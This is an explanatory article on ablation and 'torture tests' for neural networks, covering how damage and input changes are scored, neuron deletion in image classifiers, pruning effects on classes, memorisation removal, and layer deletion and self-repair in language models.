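# Torture tests for neural networks: measuring robustness by damaging the model or slightly altering its inputs

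## How a torture test works and how it is scored

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on a large set of numbers adjusted during training, and only a little on rules written by a programmer. A torture test (an informal name from engineering) damages part of a trained network or slightly alters its inputs, then measures how far its performance changes. Researchers use these tests to find out how well a network works when faulty hardware corrupts its stored numbers, or when developers shrink it to make it cheaper to run, which also damages it. Switching a part off is also one of the few direct ways to find out whether the network needs it. The procedure is much the same in every case, but the results depend heavily on a few choices that are easy to overlook.

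### The parts of a network

The smallest part in most of these tests is the neuron. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight (one of the numbers that training adjusted), adds up the products and a constant $b$, and passes the sum through a simple function $\varphi$:

$$y = \varphi(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

A common choice for $\varphi$ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. The result $y$ is the neuron's activation. A test can damage the weights, which are the same for every input, or the activations, which vary with the input. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer's output is the next layer's input.

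Today's language models use a design called the transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Inside is a stack of near-identical blocks, which most researchers simply call layers. Each block has an attention part, made of several parallel "heads" that move information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, or MLP, that works on each position separately. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, writes the block as two additions:

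$$x' = x + \text{Attention}(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x' + \text{MLP}(x')$$

The "$x\,+$" in each equation is the residual connection, which carries a layer's input around the layer and adds it to the layer's output. If someone deletes a block, $x$ still reaches the next one. Every head and every MLP adds its output to the same running total, the residual stream, so damage to one part can affect any later part.

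### The procedure

The tester first records a baseline, the undamaged model's score on unaltered inputs. To test damage, the tester sets some neurons to zero or removes a layer. To test inputs, the tester leaves the model alone and blurs the image or rewords the question. The tester then runs the same items again, so that an easier or harder set of questions cannot explain a difference, and measures the change in score. After a damage test, the tester restores the original weights before trying other damage.

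In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019), Meyes, Lu and colleagues ran a simple torture test on a network that read handwritten digits and had 30 neurons between input and output. Undamaged, the network classified 94.64% of 10,000 test images correctly. They then switched off one neuron at a time by setting its incoming weights to zero, and ran the same images again. Accuracy fell by 44.5 percentage points when they switched off one particular neuron, but by only 1.4 points for another.

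### Scores

The plainest score is the accuracy drop, $a(0) - a(d)$, where $a(0)$ is the share of items the intact model gets right and $a(d)$ the share at damage level $d$. It misleads when tasks differ in how often a blind guess succeeds. Suppose a model falls from 70% to 40% on four-option questions, and also from 70% to 40% on open questions where guessing earns nothing. Both drops are 30 points, but on the four-option questions the model only had 45 points above the guessing rate to lose. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, therefore rescale each score by its chance level $\kappa$:

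$$c(d) = \frac{a(d) - \kappa}{a(0) - \kappa}$$

On this scale the model keeps 33% of its ability on the four-option questions and 57% on the open ones.

Wang and Bagci recomputed 13 published rankings of which tasks are most fragile. In nine, the gap between tasks shrank, disappeared or reversed once they corrected for chance or compared tasks within one answer format. In one case, a language model working with longer inputs had lost 34.2 points on mathematics problems and 20.3 on multiple-choice knowledge questions. After correction, the multiple-choice loss was larger, at 70% against 48% for mathematics. The required answer format can distort a score just as badly. When Wang and Bagci asked damaged models to write each answer twice, separated by a comma, 83% of the errors at intermediate damage were responses that broke this format, and 79% of those responses still contained the correct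 answer.

For language models there is a score that needs no questions at all. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text of $T$ tokens:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

Here $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor scores 1, and a model that always spreads its probability evenly over 20 tokens, including the correct one, scores 20.

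Accuracy and perplexity are averages, so they can stay almost the same even when many individual outputs change. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with copies whose weights were stored at lower precision. Accuracy changed by 0 to 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The two kinds of flip nearly cancelled out because the models' wrong answers tended to have a smaller lead over the runner-up than their right answers did, and so changed more easily. Perplexity has the same weakness, since a token that becomes less likely can offset one that becomes more likely.

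The remedy is to compare the damaged model with its intact self. Give both the same text, call their probabilities for the next token $p_t$ and $q_t$, and compute the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_t = \sum_{v} p_t(v)\,\bigl[\log p_t(v) - \log q_t(v)\bigr], \qquad \text{KL} = \frac{D_1 + D_2 + \dots + D_T}{T}$$

The sum in $D_t$ runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and KL is the average of $D_t$ over the $T$ positions in the text. KL is zero when the two models' predicted probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge.

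KL divergence does not count changed decisions. If damage moves the probabilities of two tokens from 0.90 and 0.10 to 0.60 and 0.40, KL is about 0.23 and the preferred token stays the same. If it moves them from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, KL is under 0.001 but the preference flips. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured both KL and flips on 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 models. The number of flips at a given KL varied fourfold across models and texts, so comparing KL values from different studies reveals little about which damage changed more decisions. Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between $p_t$ and $q_t$, tracked flips much more closely. The flip rate was typically 1.05 times the total variation, with no fitting. For small changes, KL grows with the square of the disturbance,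 while flips grow in proportion to it, so a few badly affected tokens can dominate the average KL.

### Damage curves and a toy network

One level of damage gives one number. Testers usually raise the dose in steps and plot performance against it, which gives a damage curve. To boil the curve down they take the area beneath it,

$$\text{AUC} = \int_0^1 a(d)\,\mathrm{d}d,$$

with $d$ as the fraction of parts removed. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, drew such curves for image classifiers by switching off more and more neurons, and repeated each with 10 random orders of removal because a single order might be lucky.

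A curve can show a sudden failure that the area under it hides. In a toy network, three neurons contribute 4, 3 and 3 to a sum, and the answer is right if the sum exceeds 5. The intact sum is 10. Deleting any one neuron leaves 6 or 7, so the answer is still right, but deleting any two leaves 3 or 4, so it is wrong. A tester who removed each neuron on its own would report a drop of zero every time and might conclude that none matters. Redundancy explains both why the network survives the first deletion and why single deletions don't reveal that a second would make it fail.

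The toy network scores 1, 1, 0 and 0 as the deletions go from none to three. If straight lines connect these scores, the area under them is 0.5. A network that lost a third of its original accuracy with each deletion would also score 0.5. The area doesn't show whether accuracy fell gradually or suddenly, so a report that gives only the area leaves out the most useful part of the measurement.

Real networks show a milder form of the same interaction. Meyes and colleagues found that removing two neurons together lowered performance more than the sum of the two separate removals. In language models, a single deletion can also look harmless because later parts of the model compensate for the missing one, an effect called self-repair.

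### What stands in for the missing part

Switching off part of a trained model is called ablation. The part's output has to be replaced with some number, because later layers use it in their computations. Zero ablation uses 0. Mean ablation uses the part's average activation over many inputs. Resample ablation uses the part's activation on another input, drawn at random. In the toy network, suppose each neuron contributes 1 on average. Mean ablation of the two weaker neurons then gives a total of 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, which leaves the answer unchanged, whereas zero ablation of the same pair changed it.

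Researchers have disagreed for years about which value is right. Critics of zero argue that it is not neutral, because many neurons never go near it in normal use and a part stuck at zero adds its own signal to the residual stream. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) argues that zeroing even an irrelevant part can push relevant parts in later layers outside their normal working range.

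Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two effects of replacing a part's output. Deletion is the loss of the information the part carried. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value itself, which can make the rest of the network treat the input as a different one, or as something unlike anything in training. To reduce spoofing, they searched for the constant replacement value that did the least harm. They tested this on GPT-2-small, an early language model, using a task of completing sentences with the right name. For the median part, the loss from that constant was 11.1% of the loss from zero ablation, 33.0% of the loss from mean ablation and 17.7% of the loss from resampling, so most of the loss from zero ablation on this task came from spoofing.

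Mean ablation is not always gentler than zero ablation, however. Morcos and colleagues found that it did significantly more damage in image classifiers, plausibly because their networks used ReLU, which often outputs zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports evidence consistent with this explanation from grammar tests on seven language models. The drops from zero and mean ablation correlated almost perfectly (0.988 to 0.999) in five models, whose average activations were close to zero. The correlation was 0.541 in GPT-2, where the averages often differ from zero. The choice hardly matters when damaging weights instead of activations. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), replacing weights with the average weight instead of zero typically changed KL by about 2%.

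Some researchers use zero deliberately. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) defends it as an intentionally aggressive test of what happens when a group of attention heads outputs nothing, and concedes that the result doesn't faithfully estimate what the heads normally do. Zero seems right for testing hardware faults, because a neuron that has physically failed sends nothing. But it exaggerates a part's importance in normal operation whenever the part's usual output is far from zero.

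### Where the damage falls, and which task the tester scores

A tester can damage parts of a model at random or target the parts whose loss is expected to hurt most, and the results can differ greatly. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), zeroing five chosen attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized language model, lowered its score on school mathematics problems by 40.6%, while zeroing five random heads lowered it by about 6%. Zeroing the chosen heads lowered scores on general tasks by only about 1%, so a tester who measured only those tasks would have called the model robust. Mean ablation, which replaces each head's output with its average instead of zero, gave nearly the same results.

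The gap between targeted and random damage also depends on how many units are removed. In the grammar study, removing the most relevant 0.5% of units lowered accuracy by 5.34%, while removing a random 0.5% lowered it by 0.97%. When 5% of units were removed, the drops were 15.17% and 12.72%, so targeting no longer made much difference.

Any targeted result needs a random control, because removing enough of any part of a model hurts performance. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) match their random sets to the targeted set in size and mix of parts. They also measure how each removal affects performance on other tasks. The heads and MLP blocks identified for one task were important to it, but removing another task's set did almost as much harm. The difference was 0.7 percentage points under one method of choosing the parts and 5.4 under another.

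A single run of random damage is weak evidence because the result depends partly on chance. Wang and Bagci ran each random perturbation with three different draws, and two runs at the same dose typically differed in accuracy on the same task by 11.7 percentage points.

### Graceful degradation and the number of possible failures

For decades, people usually believed that neural networks degrade gracefully, losing a little performance for each part they lose. In *The Devil and the Network* (1990), Biswas and Venkatesh called this a folk theorem and tried to find where it holds. They noted that it cannot hold everywhere, because a network may store something vital in a few "grandmother cells" and fail without them.

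Their proof concerns a memory network: $n$ neurons, each linked to all the others, store patterns and recover them from slightly wrong copies. An imaginary devil cuts links at random and leaves each one in place with probability $p$. If a fraction $\rho$ of the entries in each copy is wrong, the number of patterns the network can store and recover is, for large $n$, about

$$\frac{(1-2\rho)^2\,p\,n}{2\log(p\,n^2)}$$

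For 1,000 neurons and error-free copies, the formula gives about 36 patterns with all links intact and 19 with half of them gone. Capacity falls roughly in proportion to the damage and collapses only when $p$ drops below about $\log n / n$, or about seven links per neuron in a network of 1,000. This proves graceful degradation for one kind of network under random cuts, but the proof does not cover an adversary who chooses which links to cut.

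El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2017), in *On The Robustness of a Neural Network*, took a harder line. A network has no reason to tolerate failures unless someone built it to, they argued, and if it does, that is because it has more neurons than it needs. They also showed why nobody can settle the matter by trying everything. Imagine a satellite chip with 150 neurons that may lose 50 to radiation. The number of ways to choose the 50 is

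$$\binom{150}{50} \approx 2 \times 10^{40},$$

and each of those damaged networks would need a test on every possible input. At a billion tests a second, a single input would take more than $10^{23}$ years. They turned instead to a bound computed from the network's own weights, its depth and the steepness of $\varphi$. In its worst-case form, which uses the largest weight in each layer, the bound is often too pessimistic to describe typical failures.

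When researchers can't test every combination of damaged parts, they sample combinations at random. A few dozen samples can give a fair estimate of the average effect of damage, but almost no information about the worst case. If one combination in a million breaks the network, a thousand random trials have about a 0.1% chance of hitting one. Finding such cases takes a deliberate search through the network's parts or, as with adversarial examples, through small changes to its input.

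## Deleting neurons from image classifiers

Random deletion is a poor guide to the worst case, but it can distinguish networks that perform equally well on their training data. In 2018 Morcos and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind used it to separate networks that had learned a pattern from networks that had memorised answers. A classifier that has memorised its training photographs labels all of them correctly but fails on new ones, so a perfect training score doesn't show that a network can generalise, meaning succeed on new examples.

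### Forcing a network to memorise

The study covered three networks. One classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and had two layers of neurons between input and output. The other two were convolutional networks, in which each neuron slides a small filter across the image and outputs a map of where the filter matched. An 11-layer network classified CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and a 50-layer network classified ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Deleting a neuron from a convolutional network meant setting its whole map to zero.

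Morcos and colleagues forced networks to memorise by randomly shuffling the labels of a fraction of the training images. Each label stayed as common as before, but a picture of a frog might now be labelled "truck", and a network could only get such an image right by memorising it. All the networks still reached nearly 100% accuracy on their training images. The researchers then deleted more and more neurons in random order and measured accuracy on those same images, since a network trained on random labels has nothing to generalise. Networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy significantly sooner than those trained on the original labels, although more shuffling did not always lead to faster loss.

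Deleting neurons tests only one kind of change. A layer's activity is a list of numbers, one per neuron, and useful information may be in a weighted combination of several neurons rather than in any one of them. Morcos and colleagues called both individual neurons and such combinations "single directions". To disturb the combinations too, they added random noise to every neuron at once, scaled to how much each neuron normally varies. Among the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, those trained on shuffled labels were again more fragile.

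### Why memorising should use more directions

Their explanation is that a network that has found a rule needs to store only the rule, while one that has memorised the images needs to store a separate fact for each. The memorising network's shortest possible description is therefore longer, so it uses more of its capacity and relies on more directions. This makes a random deletion more likely to remove something the network uses.

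Suppose two networks have 1,000 directions each, and the first relies on 100 of them while the second relies on 600. Ten random deletions would miss every direction in use about 35% of the time in the first network ($0.9^{10}$), but only about once in 10,000 tries in the second ($0.4^{10}$). As Morcos and colleagues noted, the argument assumes that memorising takes up a substantial share of the network. A huge network that had memorised a handful of facts would have many unused directions.

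Dropout is a common training method that switches off a random share of neurons at each step, so the network learns to work without them. Morcos and colleagues expected it to protect a memorising network from deletions only up to the share switched off in training, called the dropout rate. Such a network can store the same information in several directions, but training encourages only as many copies as it needs to withstand that rate. The researchers trained networks to classify digits with dropout rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, on true labels and on fully shuffled ones. Both kinds lost little accuracy until the deleted share reached the dropout rate, and beyond it the shuffled-label networks lost accuracy much faster. The networks trained on true labels were about equally robust at all three rates, which suggests that dropout was not the main source of their robustness.

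Another training method did help. Batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's activity during training, made CIFAR-10 networks consistently and substantially harder to damage.

### Networks trained on true labels

Shuffled labels are an artificial case, so Morcos and colleagues also trained 200 networks of identical design on unmodified CIFAR-10. The networks differed only in their random starting weights, the order of the training images and the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights). The five that generalised best withstood deletion better than the five that generalised worst. Across all 200, the area under the damage curve seemed to jump between two regimes instead of changing smoothly, possibly because the networks had learned a few distinct kinds of solution.

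A larger comparison used 96 combinations of training settings and trained two networks with each, for a total of 192. The rank correlation between area under the damage curve and test accuracy was 0.914, where 1 would mean that the two measures put the networks in the same order. The damage curve needs only training images, so using it could spare developers from setting data aside for testing. When the researchers drew 48 of the combinations at random and picked the one with the largest area, it was the most accurate of the 48 only 13% of the time, but among the five most accurate 83% of the time. On average, the chosen network was 1 percentage point less accurate than the best available.

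*Detecting Memorization in ReLU Networks* (Collins, Bigdeli and Süsstrunk, 2018) repeated the comparison on a new set of 96 CIFAR-10 networks. Networks that withstood random deletion better again made fewer errors on new images, with a correlation of −0.61. The earlier 0.914 is a different kind of correlation, measured on different networks, but the relationship is probably weaker than that figure would imply.

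### Neurons that respond to one class

Researchers had long paid special attention to neurons that respond to a single recognisable thing, such as cats. Morcos and colleagues tested whether these neurons matter more than others. They measured a neuron's selectivity as

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is its average activity on the class that excites it most and $\mu_{-\max}$ its average activity on all the others. A neuron that averages 9 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.8. One that responds equally to every class scores 0.

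A neuron's selectivity for a class was a poor guide to how much damage deleting it did. In the digit network, the rank correlation was close to zero, at 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so deleting more selective neurons tended to do less harm. Nearly all of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later ones showed no relationship. *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* (Morcos and Barrett, 2018), a plain-language account of the work, concludes that "cat neurons" are no more important than neurons with confusing activity. However, the measure covers only whole classes, so a neuron that responds to fur or wheels wherever they appear could score low and still have a clear function.

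These correlations left open whether selectivity helps a network. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) tested this by adding a penalty on selectivity to the training objective. In an 18-layer network trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, mild and moderate penalties raised test accuracy. A stronger penalty cut average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.12 and left accuracy about the same as with no penalty. Networks can evidently do without most of their class-selective neurons if they are trained without them. This is stronger evidence about whether selectivity helps than deleting the neurons after training.

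### The first layer and the later ones

The effect of a deletion also depends on its depth in the network. In *On the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Cheney, Schrimpf and Kreiman (2017) damaged AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier with five convolutional layers, one layer at a time. Before any damage, the correct class was among the network's five best guesses 79.1% of the time. After they zeroed a random half of the connections into one of the top three convolutional layers, this top-five accuracy was at least 70.8%. The same damage reduced it to 60.7% in the second layer and 26.9% in the first. In any layer above the second, they could remove over 70% of the connections and lose less than 30% of the original performance.

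The shapes of the curves suggest why. In the upper layers, performance barely changed until a large share of the connections had been removed, then fell steeply, much as it did in the three-neuron toy network. Cheney and colleagues concluded that a neuron in these layers receives several overlapping signals from below and can work with most of them missing. The first layer receives only raw pixels, which are less redundant, and its performance fell in a straight line from the start. Damage to the first layer also passes through more layers before reaching the output, but Cheney and colleagues doubted that this fully explained the difference, because the third, fourth and fifth layers were about equally robust.

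Deleting whole neurons hurt performance more than removing the same share of connections at random, in nearly every layer and at nearly every level of damage. Deleting half of the neurons in the first layer reduced the network's performance by over 95%.

Morcos and colleagues also found early layers more sensitive in all three of their networks. But for the two convolutional networks, they compared true and shuffled labels using deletions in only the last three layers. The comparison therefore shows that memorising makes the later, more tolerant layers fragile, but it doesn't test the early layers.

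### Removing the most important directions

These deletions were all random, but Collins and colleagues also tried targeted damage. They used two standard data compression methods, principal component analysis and non-negative matrix factorisation, to find the few directions that account for most of a layer's activity. They then subtracted the activity along those directions and passed only the remainder to the next layer. On image and sound classifiers, this reversed the ranking, making the networks with no forced memorisation the most vulnerable. Collins and colleagues presented this as evidence against the claim that such networks depend less on single directions.

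The DeepMind argument about storage fits this result. If a network that has found a rule relies on 100 directions out of 1,000, a random deletion usually misses them, but someone who knows which 100 they are can destroy everything by deleting only those. The reply therefore doesn't dispute the experimental finding, but it narrows what the finding means. Networks that generalise are robust to random damage because most of the damage falls where little is stored, and they may still have vulnerable points. The comparison is a little unfair to these networks, since removing the directions that carry most of the activity takes more away from a network whose activity is concentrated in a few, but an adversary would look for those directions.

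### Pruning harms some classes more than others

Robustness to random deletion encouraged engineers to shrink networks by pruning, which means permanently setting weights to zero, usually the smallest ones. Pruning reduces average accuracy only slightly. In *Selective Brain Damage*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) studied how this loss varied between classes. They trained 30 copies of a 50-layer ImageNet classifier at each level of pruning, and 30 without any, to account for chance differences between training runs. They pruned gradually during training, which is gentler than sudden deletion because the remaining weights can adjust. For each class, they checked whether accuracy had changed by more or less than the average.

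| Weights removed | Change in average accuracy (points) | Classes that departed from the average | Class with the largest relative loss (change in points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.02 | 51 | chameleon (−2.66) |
| 30% | −0.2 | 69 | cleaver (−4.73) |
| 50% | −0.8 | 145 | frying pan (−5.46) |
| 70% | −1.7 | 317 | tow truck (−8.6) |
| 90% | −4.1 | 582 | muzzle (−16.93) |

The first row is weak evidence, because a 5% significance threshold applied to 1,000 classes would flag about 50 by chance. The later rows far exceed that number. With 90% of the weights removed, accuracy on muzzles fell four times as much as average accuracy, while accuracy on CD players rose by 4.67 points. The effect was much smaller on CIFAR-10, where at most two of the ten classes were affected.

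Hooker and colleagues also identified the images on which the pruned networks' most common answer differed from the unpruned networks'. At 90% pruning, these made up about 10% of the ImageNet test set. Volunteers who inspected a sample judged that 22% had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 12% of other images, and that 41% required a fine distinction, such as rock crab from fiddler crab, compared with 7%. Unpruned networks also did badly on these images. Pruning seems to first harm performance on the images the network was already least sure of, which is hard to see in average accuracy because such images are a minority.

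### Memorised images and memorised text

Unusual and mislabelled images are also the ones a network has to memorise. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) gave 10% of CIFAR-10's training images a wrong label and trained a small convolutional network until it gave the assigned label for nearly all of them. For each image, they then searched for the neurons whose removal would change the network's answer while disturbing other images as little as possible. Changing the answer took 5.1 deletions on average for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. The neurons involved were scattered over many layers. This helps to explain the 2018 result, since a network with thousands of answers that each depend on so few neurons will lose some of them almost wherever it is damaged.

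They also changed the training so that each image could use a few reserved neurons in addition to the shared ones. Deleting all the reserved neurons afterwards cut accuracy on the mislabelled images from 99.3% to 3.1% and raised accuracy on new images from 79.3% to 82.7%. With ordinary dropout, the network still memorised 99.5% of the wrong labels.

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied the same question in language models, which can reproduce passages of their training text word for word. The usual test gives the model the first 32 tokens of a passage and counts the passage as memorised if the model continues with exactly the next 32. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, they estimated how much each weight of Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, had contributed to learning 64 memorised passages. Setting the top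 0.002% of the eligible weights to zero stopped the model from reproducing any of the passages. Its average loss (the logarithm of perplexity) on other text changed by less than 0.1, or roughly 10% in perplexity. In models of up to a billion weights, zeroing one attention head removed most of the recall but raised the loss more, by about 0.25. Searching the same way, they found no such head in models of 1.4 billion weights or more.

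Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, achieved a similar result by removing far more. They searched GPT-2-XL, an older model with 1,200 attention heads, for heads it could lose without getting worse at predicting Wikipedia text, and zeroed the 729 they found. The number of memorised passages fell from 5,540 to 473, and perplexity on Wikipedia text improved from 10.08 to 9.16. Zeroing 729 random heads reduced memorised passages further, to 330, but raised perplexity to 146.82, so the model also lost its general ability. A search using a different text collection found a different set of heads, and removing those also suppressed recall. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro concluded that memorisation is spread across the heads.

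That conclusion is compatible with the tiny set of weights in Pythia, because recall can depend on many parts of a model and still fail when a few are missing. Some of the apparent fragility of memorised text also comes from the scoring, since one wrong token fails the whole passage. If damage left each of the 32 tokens a 95% chance of coming out right, independently of the others, the whole passage would survive only about 19% of the time ($0.95^{32}$). Even in undamaged models, Eichin and colleagues could not reproduce 10 to 20% of the passages that earlier researchers had listed as memorised, and they suspected that small numerical differences between computers were the cause.

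The 2026 results partly support the 2018 conclusion, since memorised content was again easier to destroy than general ability. But the damage that separated the two was targeted, and random damage to GPT-2-XL ruined both. The results also don't support the idea that memorising must occupy many directions, at least for 64 passages in a model with a billion weights, a case the DeepMind argument set aside. Eichin and colleagues chose the weights using the same passages they tested, so their result doesn't show that memorisation in general is stored in so few weights.

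Removing memories without other damage is also harder than these figures suggest. In *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026), pruning neurons or weights suppressed memorisation in small test models but substantially lowered their accuracy, especially in mathematics. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found a likely reason in two-layer networks trained to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Even with 80% of the training answers wrong, the networks learned the correct rule internally, but memorised wrong answers masked it in their output. Each neuron's weights contained a wave pattern, and keeping only its strongest frequency recovered nearly perfect accuracy on new sums. Deleting the neurons that seemed to serve memorisation helped much less, because most neurons contributed to both memorisation and the correct rule.

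## Removing and reordering the layers of language models

Deleting a whole layer removes thousands of neurons. This destroys older image classifiers, but it often changes surprisingly little in networks with residual connections, which include today's language models.

### Why a network can survive the loss of a layer

*Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) compared a plain network with a residual network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. Deleting any one layer of the 15-layer plain network reduced its accuracy to chance. The residual network had 110 layers, grouped into 54 blocks with a residual connection around each. It had not been trained to handle missing blocks, yet deleting any one block made no noticeable difference, apart from a modest loss of accuracy for the few blocks that shrink the image.

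Writing out a network of two blocks shows why. Call the input $x_0$ and the blocks' computations $f_1$ and $f_2$:

$$x_1 = x_0 + f_1(x_0)$$

$$x_2 = x_1 + f_2(x_1) = x_0 + f_1(x_0) + f_2\bigl(x_0 + f_1(x_0)\bigr)$$

In a residual network with two blocks, the input can reach the output by four paths: around both blocks, through the first only, through the second only, or through both. Deleting the first block leaves $x_0 + f_2(x_0)$, which keeps two of the four. A plain network computes $f_2(f_1(x_0))$ and has only one path, so deleting either block breaks that path.

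Each extra block doubles the number of paths, so 54 blocks give $2^{54}$, and each deletion halves what is left. After Veit and colleagues deleted 10 random blocks, only about one path in a thousand remained, yet the network's error rate rose only from 6% to about 20%. The paths that matter most are short. Nearly all of the training signal travelled along paths through 5 to 17 blocks, and short paths are more likely to avoid the deleted blocks. The share of paths through $k$ blocks that survives 10 deletions is

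$$\binom{44}{k} \Big/ \binom{54}{k},$$

which is 34% for paths through 5 blocks but only about 1 in 2,800 for paths through 27. Deleting 20 blocks caused a severe loss.

Veit and colleagues also swapped random pairs of blocks, which creates paths the network never used in training. Error again rose smoothly with the amount of shuffling. They compared the network to an ensemble, a group of separate networks that gets gradually worse as networks are removed. The comparison is loose, because the paths share the same blocks and $f_2$ mixes its inputs instead of handling each path separately. Counting paths also can't show which block matters most, since deleting any block removes exactly half of the paths.

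### Deleting and swapping layers in language models

In language models, some layers matter far more than others. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, studied five families of models (GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5) with 124 million to 6.9 billion weights and 12 to 48 layers. They ran each model on a million tokens of mixed text while either deleting one layer or swapping two neighbouring layers. To delete a layer, they set everything it adds to the residual stream to zero. To swap two layers, they ran them in reverse order, so that layer 8, for example, ran before layer 7. They measured KL divergence from the intact model and counted how often the most probable next token stayed the same.

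With one layer deleted or two neighbouring layers swapped, the models kept 72–95% of their original top predictions without retraining. That range must exclude the first layer, because deleting or swapping it was catastrophic in every model. Models with a damaged first layer spread their probability thinly over many tokens instead of repeating one. Swapping the last two layers was similarly destructive in some model families, but GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions. Among the middle layers, swapping two neighbours did less harm than deleting one layer, which suggests that some layers can run in either order.

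Deleting one layer removes 8% of the layers in the smallest GPT-2 but only 2% in the largest. Even 95% agreement, the upper end of the range, means that about 5 in every 100 tokens change. In a written answer, each changed token becomes part of the text the model continues from.

### Four proposed stages of processing

To explain why the ends are fragile and the middle is not, Lad and colleagues proposed that language models process text in four stages.

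The first proposed stage is detokenization. A long word such as "circumnavigate" reaches the model in several pieces, and the early layers combine them. In Pythia 2.8B, one attention head in layer 2 moved information from a word's earlier pieces to its last piece, but did not do this for unrelated tokens. Attention in the early layers also concentrated on the nearest few tokens and became less local with depth. If the first layer prepares the input for all the others, deleting it gives them inputs unlike any they received in training.

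In the second stage, feature engineering, the layers build representations of meaning. Lad and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a layer's activity, to judge whether a word such as "bank" had the same meaning in two sentences. The probes' accuracy rose up to the middle layers and then fell. The researchers also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an intermediate layer to show what the model would predict if it stopped there. At this stage the predictions were still spread over many tokens, so the model had information about meaning but had not yet turned it into a confident prediction.

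That happens in the third stage, prediction ensembling. From about the midpoint of the model onwards, the predictions measured with the logit lens narrowed. "Prediction neurons", whose output weights strongly raise the scores of particular tokens, became common and peaked about 85% of the way through. Lad and colleagues tested whether these neurons work together by trying to predict from their activity whether the next token would end in "-ing". Probes trained on several prediction neurons were more accurate than probes trained on one, and sometimes more accurate than the model itself. Such overlap would explain why the model can do without a layer in this region.

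The last stage, residual sharpening, is supposed to remove unwanted candidates. "Suppression neurons", which lower the scores of particular tokens, outnumbered prediction neurons in the final layers, where the MLPs also made their largest additions to the residual stream. In some Pythia models, though, the predictions became more spread out again at the very end, so their final layers may moderate an overconfident guess instead of sharpening it.

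The deletion results support separating the first and last layers from the middle ones, but they don't show where the second stage ends and the third begins. The evidence for that boundary comes from the probes, the logit lens and the neuron counts. A probe can find information that the model never uses, and a neuron's output weights show how it could affect a prediction but not how much the prediction depends on it.

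### Self-repair

Middle layers may also look dispensable because other layers compensate for them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found this self-repair in a 7-billion-weight model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave the model 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as which sport a named player played. Then they replaced one layer's attention output with the output that layer produced on other prompts.

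They measured damage as the change in the logit of the model's top answer, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. A layer's direct effect is what it adds to that score with every other layer held fixed. Its total effect is how much the score changes when the layer is deleted and the later layers' outputs can change too. If deleting a layer disrupts the layers that depend on it, the total effect should be at least as large as the direct effect, but it was smaller for most prompts and layers.

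In one example, McGrath and colleagues disabled the attention part of layer 18, and the attention part of layer 20 then contributed more to the answer. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. The MLPs in late layers, which normally lower the top answer's score, also lowered it less when the disabled attention layer was no longer raising it. At middle depths, where compensation was strongest, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

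Suppose a layer adds 10 points to the right answer's score. If someone deletes it and the later layers restore 7, the measured loss is 3:

$$\underbrace{-3}_{\text{total effect}} = \underbrace{-10}_{\text{direct effect}} + \underbrace{7}_{\text{compensation}}$$

Deleting another layer that adds only 4 points and has no backup would cause a loss of 4 points, so ranking the two layers by deletion would put them in the wrong order. McGrath and colleagues therefore warned against treating a weak deletion effect as proof that a part is unimportant. The early layers show the opposite problem. They had almost no direct effect on the answer but a large total effect, because the later layers build on their output.

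Earlier researchers had found backup heads in GPT-2 and suspected that dropout had produced them. DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for backups to form. It is still unclear why a model would learn to survive damage that never happens in normal use. McGrath and colleagues suggested that training might occasionally break parts of the network and so reward backups, but they called this conjecture.

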